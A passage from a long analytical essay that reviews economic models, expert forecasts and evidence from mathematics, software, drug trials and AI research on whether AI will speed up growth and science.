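With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/P). If C and P both start at 1, output is also 1. Ten times as much cognition raises output to 1.82, and unlimited cognition raises it only to 2. At this elasticity, the production function has the same form as Amdahl's law, with C in place of s.

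*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), by two Stanford economists, gives a formula for the maximum gain in output when σ is below 1. If a group of tasks accounts for a share k of all costs, making machines infinitely productive at those tasks multiplies output by (1/(1 − k))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for half of labour income, or about a third of output. The table applies their formula to software, to cognitive work, and to a group of tasks that makes up half of output.

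| Elasticity σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (one-third) | Half of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times | 512 times |

The cap is tight in the upper rows and almost meaningless in the last one, so the argument depends on the value of σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, prefer higher values, citing a review of US studies of capital and labour that found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. But those studies measured how easily machines as a whole replace workers as a whole. Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from σ between tasks, because firms can also move a task from people to machines, so the measured range may be too high here. Nobody has seen an economy in which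 a third of all work became free, so every value is an extrapolation.

The table is also based on the assumption that the people and equipment no longer needed for the automated tasks do nothing else. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that they all move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there. With half of the tasks automated and σ = 0.5, this doubles P, and output rises fourfold instead of twofold. With 90% of tasks automated, it rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The truth probably lies between these assumptions, because workers can retrain for some of the remaining tasks, such as care work, but can't replace infrastructure such as power stations.

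### Weak links

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. In their model, growth can stay modest even when machines do almost everything, because of an effect that William Baumol described in the 1960s. As machines make some things cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on things that are still slow to produce, such as nursing, and the economy's average growth comes to depend mostly on these. The model also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

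Charles Jones has since developed this into a theory of "weak links", tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. On his account, growth speeds up greatly only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

Jones and Tonetti tested the idea on American history. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so most of the gain from automation comes from moving tasks from people to machines. If private business had kept the 1950 division of tasks between people and machines while machines kept improving, its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023 would have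 been at least 87% lower.

The evidence for these figures is thin. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each task in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes a real economy.

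The infinite result disappears if some essential tasks always need people. Suppose machines become infinitely good at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%. With σ = 0.3, output rises about 3.6 times, and growth then falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Weak links permanently limit growth only in this case. Otherwise they delay the acceleration, by decades in these simulations, but don't prevent it.

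Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they have changed since an earlier version. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes that version, in which output would be 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) gives 13% growth by 2040 as the fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

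AI could change a lot even if output grows slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts Jones's forecast but suggests that AI could speed up research on diseases such as cancer, a benefit often neglected in discussions of jobs and output. Jones also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits while its dangers arrive sooner. An AI that is superhuman only at programming won't transform the economy, but someone could use it to break into the financial system.

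### Estimates for the next ten years

The best-known small estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he multiplied the share of economic activity he thought AI would affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. The result is a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. He kept the share low because he thought most tasks within AI's reach were either of low value or not yet ones it could do reliably.

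Others soon produced larger estimates with similar methods. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure. In its review of this research, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how much automation is profitable. OECD researchers expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity in the countries most exposed to it. The Wharton Budget Model's 2025 projection, closer to Acemoglu's, is that GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035.

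The highest of these ten-year forecasts is almost 19 times the lowest. None of them is an upper limit on what AGI could do. Acemoglu's calculation describes what firms might do with the systems of 2023 and 2024, and most of it would have to be redone for a system that could do nearly all cognitive work.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion without a growth model. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*), on a timescale of decades.

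Proponents of this view separate three stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method or ability, which researchers measure with benchmarks. Innovation turns the ability into a product usable for real work. Diffusion is the spread of that product, first to early users and then to organisations that change how they work because of it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a jump in benchmark scores is of little help in predicting when the economy will change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists companies' need to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation among the causes of delay.

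Narayanan uses figures from 2024 to show the gap between how widely people use AI and how much it raises productivity. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes each assisted hour 25% more productive, labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%. These figures describe an early stage of adoption, and they would have to grow a great deal before AI had a transformative effect.

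His historical example is the electric factory. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The large gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first public power stations, once each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the building around the flow of work.

Slow adoption can also limit invention. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they need experience on real roads to become safe, and their makers can't put many on the road until they are safe.

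The argument is convincing for AI that works as a tool but less so for AGI, because a firm could employ an AGI much as it employs a remote worker, without reorganising first. AI could also plan the reorganisation, and new firms designed around it could take customers from firms that are slow to change. None of this speeds up the licensing of a medicine or the construction of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of decades on how people adopted earlier technologies, and that history could be a poor guide if AI does part of the work of adoption.

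### Ways around the bottlenecks

The simplest reply to Amdahl's law is to run more projects at once. Suppose companies start 50 drugs a year and each takes ten years. With unlimited thinking, they might start 500 a year, each taking six years. Patients would still wait six years for any one drug, but from then on ten times as many drugs would arrive every year. The companies would need far more patients and trial staff, although very effective drugs would need smaller trials, as Amodei points out. Parallel work helps less when each project depends on the last one. In 30 years there is time for three successive generations of ten-year drugs, or five of six-year drugs.

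Simulation could remove some of the slow steps. Car makers already run many crash tests in software because they understand well how steel bends. Nobody has an equally good model of the human body, and building one would take measurements that only experiments can supply. Simulation is therefore likely to replace trials first in fields where people already understand most of what they are simulating.

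Robots would let AI also do physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu think the difficulty of this work is one of the better reasons to expect slow growth. They note that an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000 in 2015. Mass production could greatly lower the price, but factories would still have to make each robot. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, a small fraction of the human workforce.

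Governments can change their rules, and Erdil and Besiroglu think they would be under great pressure to do so if AI could multiply output several times. They point out that England once banned exporting machinery and stopped skilled workers from emigrating. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers often got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about rules within a country. Many rich countries have held back nuclear power for decades despite its value. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties because governments wanted the military advantage.

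### The argument for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year, about ten times the usual rate. At 30% a year, the economy doubles every two years and eight months.

Erdil and Besiroglu build on a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback made growth accelerate until around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore the feedback, because an economy can turn output into AI workers much faster than it can raise more people. They report that Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

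Their own case starts with the same feedback. They infer from Bloom's data on research productivity that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If doubling the workers, machines and other inputs raises output by 60% before any new ideas, the two effects together double it (1.6 × 1.25 = 2). The larger economy can then double its inputs again. Growth accelerates if the direct effect exceeds 60%. A perfect copy of every factory, farm and worker would raise output by 100%, which leaves some room for inputs that nobody can copy, such as land.

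Explosive growth could also come from adding AI workers, even without new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that running the equivalent of one worker would take about $15,000 of computing. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year. But the price depends on how much computation a brain performs. If a brain performs ten times more than they assume, the required investment rises to 100% of output, which is impossible until hardware becomes cheaper.

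A single large jump in output would count as explosive growth if it happened quickly enough. If AI automated 90% of tasks and output rose a hundredfold, growth would average more than 30% a year as long as the rise took less than about 17½ years.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and don't think any of them is likely to succeed alone. They rate five as unlikely to prevent such growth: regulation, inputs that cannot grow quickly, slow automation, unreliable AI, and errors in economic statistics. They rate the other four as very unlikely to prevent it: unexpectedly hard research, people's preference for human service, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, and physical limits.

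The objection about inputs comes closest to the weak-link argument. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the first farmers, and one major bottleneck appeared in that time, the slowdown in population growth. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth becomes ten times faster. They then lower this estimate because towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, and because China's economy grew by 10% a year for a long time and by 15% in a single year. But China was copying existing technology, and the world as a whole has no more advanced economy to copy, so that single year is weak evidence that the world economy could grow by 30% a year.

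They also answer the objection about slow automation with an example that supports the optimists more than they claim. A ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years would not be explosive by their definition, but it would mean growth of about 12% a year, faster than any large economy has sustained for so long. Growth well below 30% a year can still transform life within a generation.

If AGI arrives, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%. Jones and Tonetti would not necessarily disagree, since their own model explodes once machines can do every task. The two papers differ mainly over how hard it is to do without the last tasks that need humans and how many years it will take to automate them. Erdil and Besiroglu add that chip production, energy use or military strength could still grow explosively even if a preference for human service held GDP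 down.

### What economists and forecasters expect

The best evidence on expert opinion is a survey by Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In it, 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public forecast annualised US GDP growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050.

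Participants gave one forecast that took everything into account and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenario does not specify how widely people use AI.

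| Median forecast of annual growth | All things considered, 2030 | All things considered, 2050 | Rapid AI progress, 2030 | Rapid AI progress, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and superforecasters about 13%. The 2030 forecasts for that scenario are a poor guide to its effects, because the abilities might arrive only at the end of the period. The 2050 forecasts are more informative because they allow about two decades for the economy to adjust, but they are still modest. Income per person normally rises about sevenfold in a century. Even if population stayed constant, a sevenfold rise would take 38 years at the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% annual growth and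 57 years at the economists' 3.5%.

The economists said they were cautious mostly because adoption is slow, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Pethokoukis, a commentator who favours faster growth, also doubts the more dramatic predictions. *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026) calls the economic argument in the AI 2040 scenario weak, even for readers who accept its assumptions about technology.

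The median forecasts are quite uncertain. For 2050 under rapid progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. AI experts put the upper figure at 9.3%. The sample is also small and may not be typical, because only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference to the growth forecasts, but it can't correct for differences in opinion between those who took part and those who declined.

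Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about 2050 came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive. Evidence of how much AI speeds up work that still depends on slow experiments and scarce equipment would therefore do more to settle the dispute than better benchmark results.

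## Evidence on whether more thinking speeds up science

Fields of research differ greatly in how much they need besides thought. A pure mathematician needs little except time to think. A programmer also needs reviewers and users, and a biologist has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. If the critics are right about bottlenecks, AI should speed up mathematics the most and medicine the least.

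### Open problems on a fixed budget

AI companies have produced most of the impressive AI results in mathematics, but they have seldom disclosed how many problems they tried or how much they spent. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which both are public. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose the 68 he thought most important and difficult. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that standard.

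In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access, only an offline library of mathematics papers. They had to write each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

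The score probably understates what Astra could discover on that budget, because translating a proof into Lean can take more work than finding it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an Erdős conjecture about points exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Epoch also gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five of the problems for a little over $220,000. The original run cost about $20,000, so 11 times the spending produced 2.5 times the solutions. In the research production function, that would mean an exponent L of about 0.38, or strong diminishing returns. Five solutions are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the extra attempts did not follow a fixed protocol. But Astra solved one problem in all six attempts at it and another in all four, and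 it never solved most of the others. Repeating the same model's work therefore seems to bring limited gains.

By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a newer, unreleased OpenAI model. The rise from 2 to 17 suggests that a better model can solve problems that an older one had failed to solve even with more attempts, but it is not a rise in a benchmark score, because the later solutions had no common budget.

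### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results followed one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If each group answered one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems. This is not a measured success rate, because OpenAI chose what to publish.

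OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether the model succeeds on a random sample of open problems or only on certain kinds.

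OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the remaining results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

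A correct result may still be unimportant. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. If his sample were typical, about 170 of the 722 manuscripts would interest specialists, which is still a very large number for one model to produce in one batch.

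### What mathematicians have verified since

The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked the most thoroughly. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it. Experts had already confirmed that Lean's library states the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

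This is stronger evidence than a human referee could give for an argument of that length. Before the Clay Mathematics Institute considers the prize, a solution still has to appear in a suitable publication, win general acceptance, and then wait two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. But mathematicians can use the theorem immediately. Alpöge says his proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis. If so, it confirms many results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the general form.

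A Lean check verifies only what the code proves. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code for the solution does not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code still contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

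The company's claims of 26 October are less settled. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain search problems always take exponentially growing time in the worst case. If the disproof is correct, some of those problems are easier than computer scientists had widely assumed. Limits on computing that rest on unproved conjectures are therefore less secure than Landauer's limit, which follows from well-tested physics.

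OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month before releasing it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit of Columbia University rejects the claim that the manuscript solves half of the prize problem. He also argues that a related theory in the manuscript has nothing to do with the Standard Model, because it lacks a Higgs field. A checker cannot settle that objection, because it concerns whether the mathematics describes the intended physics.

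### Proofs that nobody understands

AI and Lean have removed much of the delay in finding and checking proofs. The next delay is in people understanding the results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among the 722 manuscripts. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown the paper away because he could not follow it.

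Mathematicians can sometimes build on a result without understanding its proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him several technical difficulties. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which retells the interview, he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, and nobody had yet verified it. The proof therefore speeds up his work, but any result he builds on it depends on an unchecked argument.

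Understanding may matter more than the number of problems solved. Terence Tao argued in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* quotes him saying that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful" to mathematics in the long term. If mathematicians value a proof mainly for the methods it teaches them, hundreds of unreadable proofs may add less than a few clear ones. AI may learn to explain its proofs, which would shorten this delay too.

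Mathematicians have adopted AI tools quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that authors acknowledged using AI in 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, though they credited it with a substantial research contribution in only 6%. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that adoption always takes decades.

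### Software

Software needs no laboratory either, but people have to review it, maintain it and want to use it. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that the use of AI tools among 802 developers was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

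Part of the gain in coding is lost before release because AI has not sped up the other work as much. Suppose a team writes ten changes a week and its reviewers can check 13. If AI raises the number of changes to 28, the team can still complete only 13, or 30% more than before, unless it hires more reviewers or checks less carefully. By Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding would also produce 30% more releases if coding made up about 36% of the work. These calculations are only illustrations, because they use the highest estimate of the increase in coding activity, 180%.

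With AI, a developer might also split one large change into five small ones, or start projects that were not worth the effort before. Both raise activity without a matching rise in finished products. The extra projects are likely to be less valuable on average, since developers had presumably chosen the best ideas first.

The loss between release and use has a different cause. People have limited time and need for new software, so new programs compete mostly for the same users. But downloads are an imperfect measure of value. They exclude programs written for a single office, which AI makes much cheaper to produce. They also rise late, since a useful tool can take years to become known.

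An earlier set of experiments gives stronger evidence of causation, though with much older tools. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three trials, covering 4,867 developers, in which companies gave an AI coding assistant to a randomly chosen group. Developers with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks. As in the later studies, a completed task is a step towards useful software but does not show that anyone benefited from it.

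### The enzyme system and the question of credit

In biology, it can be hard even to tell what AI contributed. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group's account is right, Claude contributed after years of laboratory work, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly AI could have made the discovery without that work. Claude might still have saved the group months of analysis. To measure the time saved, an outsider would need to know what the researchers had told the model and what they would have tried next.

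Mathematicians have had similar disputes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Combining existing ideas is normal in research and can save a lot of time. But forecasters who credit the model with the whole discovery will overestimate what it could do in a field where nobody has supplied such ideas.

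### Why testing more compounds has not produced more drugs

Drug research shows what can happen when one part of science becomes much faster. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelt backwards. Over part of that period, chemists became able to make hundreds of times more compounds each year, and robots made testing them far cheaper.

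Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). A laboratory test is useful only to the extent that its results predict what will happen in patients. They calculated that raising the correlation between test results and patient outcomes by 0.1 can help as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many compounds.

A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose the true value of compounds in patients follows a bell curve, and a company picks the compound with the highest test score. On average, the true value of its choice is r × m, where r is the correlation between test scores and true values, and m is the expected highest score among the compounds tested, in standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the result.

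| Compounds tested | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 2.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 3.65 |

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing ten times as many compounds. Testing a thousand compounds at r = 0.75 works as well as testing a million at r = 0.5. The expected quality of the chosen compound is proportional to r, but it rises very slowly with the number of compounds tested because extreme values are rare.

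This weakens the case that AI will transform medicine by proposing more molecules. It is less of a problem for Amodei, who also expects AI to invent better ways of measuring and testing. An AI that improved r would help far more than one that designed another million compounds. However, researchers can only find out whether a new test predicts human results by checking it against data from trials and patient records.

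### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

The clinical evidence so far fits this explanation. In a 2024 analysis, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the drugs and vaccines discovered with AI that had completed trials by the end of 2023. The table compares their results with industry averages for 2011 to 2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group.

| Stage | Average length | Usual success rate | AI-discovered drugs |
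|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I (mainly safety) | 2.3 years | 52% | 21 of 24 |
| Phase II (first real test of benefit) | 3.6 years | 29% | 4 of 10 |
| Phase III (large trials) | 3.3 years | 58% | too few to count |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | too few to count |

AI-discovered drugs did much better than usual in Phase I. Chemists can already predict a good deal about whether a molecule will be toxic or reach the bloodstream, and AI seems to have made them better at it. Phase II tests whether the drug helps patients, which depends on whether the researchers understood the disease. Four of ten Phase II trials of AI-discovered drugs succeeded, compared with the usual 29%, but with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

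If the Phase I success rate rose from 52% to 87.5% and nothing else changed, the share of drugs that get from first trial to approval would rise from about 8% to 13%. That would be valuable, but each successful drug would still spend about ten and a half years in trials and review. The analysis covers drugs that companies designed before the current generation of models, so it sets no limit on what newer systems can do.

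Testing the lung drug rentosertib in people has taken longer than designing it. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target in a fatal lung disease and to design the molecule, and it took about 18 months to get from the protein to a candidate drug. The company first gave the drug to volunteers in late 2021, and *Nature Medicine* published results from an early Phase II trial in June 2025. In that trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20.

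This result is promising, but only 18 patients received the highest dose. The trials had already taken more than twice as long as the design. If a typical programme spends five years before its first trial and AI halves that, total development time falls from 15.5 years to 13, so drugs arrive only about 1.2 times as fast.

### What slows biology in the laboratory

The biologist and writer Niko McCarty examines Amodei's forecast in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2025). He shares much of Amodei's hope for biology but argues that progress is held back because laboratory experiments are too slow and expensive, and because biologists lack measurements of living cells across different scales of time and size.

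Some of the delay comes from waiting for cells to grow. *E. coli* bacteria can divide about every 20 minutes in good conditions, while many human cells in a dish take about a day. Growing one cell into about a million takes twenty divisions, which is less than seven hours for the bacteria and almost three weeks for the human cells. A researcher may be able to choose a faster organism, or avoid growing cells by using cell extracts that still make proteins.

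Most of McCarty's remedies would make each experiment quicker, or cheap enough to run thousands at once. His argument supports the critics' view of the present, but it also supports the optimists' view of what might change, because nearly all the delays he describes are technical problems that people could solve. It implies that a country would get more science from AI if it funded laboratories and instruments as well as data centres.

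### Effects on science as a whole

Large studies of published papers find that scientists who use AI publish more, but they cannot easily show that science progresses faster. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower and led to 22% less follow-on engagement between scientists.

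The comparison does not prove that AI caused the difference, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may have adopted it first. The narrowing is also small compared with the rise in output. The narrowing matters mostly because it likely arises from AI working best where data is plentiful, which may draw researchers towards established questions and away from questions that require collecting new data. A field could then publish far more while making fewer of the new measurements that later discoveries depend on.

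Language models have also increased the volume of writing. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied about two million preprints and estimated that researchers who began using a model for writing produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex prose had previously been associated with better papers, but among papers written with a model's help it was associated with worse ones. Editors therefore lost a rough signal of quality just as submissions increased, and the number of papers became a poorer measure of scientific progress.

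### A study that MIT disowned

A November 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, appeared to supply the missing evidence. It described an AI tool that a large American company had introduced to 1,018 materials scientists. The company had supposedly given the tool to different teams at random times, which would have let him separate its effect from other causes. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

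Acemoglu and the economist David Autor praised the paper, and journalists and researchers cited it widely. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper's removal from a preprint site and said that the author was no longer at the university.

Readers should give the figures no weight. They were persuasive partly because optimists expected a gain like the 44% in the laboratory, and critics expected a fall like the one to 17% in products. The data supposedly came from a private company, so nobody outside could check it. The same difficulty affects honest studies, including AI companies' accounts of their own models' discoveries.

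### Results that would favour either side

Fields where experiments are slow would give a clearer test than mathematics, which cannot settle the dispute because both sides expect fast progress where research needs no experiments. A good test is Phase II drug trials, whose results come years before a drug reaches patients and depend on whether researchers have understood the disease.

Suppose newer AI systems raised the Phase II success rate from 29% to 50%. About 40 completed trials would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding that improvement would favour the optimists, especially if researchers had not simply chosen easier diseases. The optimists' case would be stronger still if the time from first human dose to approval fell from ten years to four or five without a loss of safety. For a full tenfold speed-up, American regulators would eventually have to approve around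 500 new drugs a year instead of about 50, or the drugs they approved would have to be much better.

The critics would be right about medicine, at least for now, if several times more drugs entered trials but Phase II success stayed near 29% and trials took as long as before. In software, their view would gain support if coding activity kept multiplying but the use of new programs, including private ones, hardly grew. A flat number of drug approvals in 2030 would be much weaker evidence for them, because most drugs approved that year will have entered trials around 2020, before any of the systems in this dispute existed.

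## Evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development

AI research has fewer slow steps than medicine. Most of its experiments run on computer chips and finish within hours or weeks, so AI could speed it up more than most sciences. This speed-up could also make forecasts about everything else less reliable, because better AI can help build its own successor, a process called recursive self-improvement.

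Suppose AI systems have gained about 7.5 points a year on some scale of ability, and a forecaster expects a gain of 10 to 20 points over the next two years. If AI doubles the pace of research, the score passes the top of that range after 16 months, or sooner if each gain also speeds up the next. Any bound based on the past pace of AI research therefore depends on how much AI speeds up its own development.

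### Returns to research effort

A model's software efficiency is the ability its developers get from a fixed amount of computing. If a better training method reaches the same ability with half the computing, efficiency has doubled. Economists who study the feedback use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the research production function for science as a whole, r is 1/b if there is no crowding.

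In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The last column of the table assumes the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient.

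| r | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 29% less | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 11% less | 25 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 35% more | almost 18 years |

A modest error in r can therefore change a forecast from two years to nearly two decades. The parameter r also supplies a number that was missing from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

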